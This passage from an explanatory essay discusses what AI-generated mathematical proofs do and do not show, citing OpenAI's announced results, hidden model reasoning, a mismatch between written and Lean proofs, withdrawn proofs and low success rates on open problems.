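Finding the proof doesn't show that the model used a procedure, meaning a method that gives the right result for every problem of a kind. Logicians showed in the 1930s that mathematics as a whole has no such method, because no algorithm can decide, for every statement, whether it has a proof. Mathematicians use experience and analogy to choose what to try, and strict rules to make sure that each step is valid. A model that proves new theorems needs some way to do both. Learned associations could be very useful for choosing what to try, and some of the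 ideas may come from existing work. Scientific American reports a mathematician's complaint that OpenAI's announcement of another result, on the soficity problem in group theory, left out two recent papers that had already made progress.

How the models find these proofs is largely hidden. OpenAI's *model disproves discrete geometry conjecture* states that an earlier result came from a general-purpose reasoning model, without a system built to search through proof strategies. Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that the model's chain of thought for that result was public, but OpenAI had released a rewritten summary instead. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that only ten of the 372 results in an October release came with the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts.

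The finished proof may reveal little about this either. Yuen's *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* describes a proof that explains routine preliminaries at length but introduces the crucial idea deep in the paper without comment. OpenAI published a written proof and a Lean proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A Cambridge team found that the two don't correspond, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. The team's leader believes the Lean proof does solve the problem, and OpenAI suggests that its models may have found two different proofs.

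New proofs also don't show how reliable a model is on ordinary questions. OpenAI's 372 results came from about 4,000 problems, so the model produced a result for fewer than one in ten. That rate is extraordinary for open problems, but people mostly see the successes. Leech and colleagues note that by 10 October OpenAI had also withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired 14 others. When a computer can check each attempt, even a method that usually fails can yield a set of proofs that are all correct. Most everyday questions have no such check, and the user sees the first answer. Even on easy questions, the best models in Kelly and colleagues' exam did noticeably worse when they had to be right every time.
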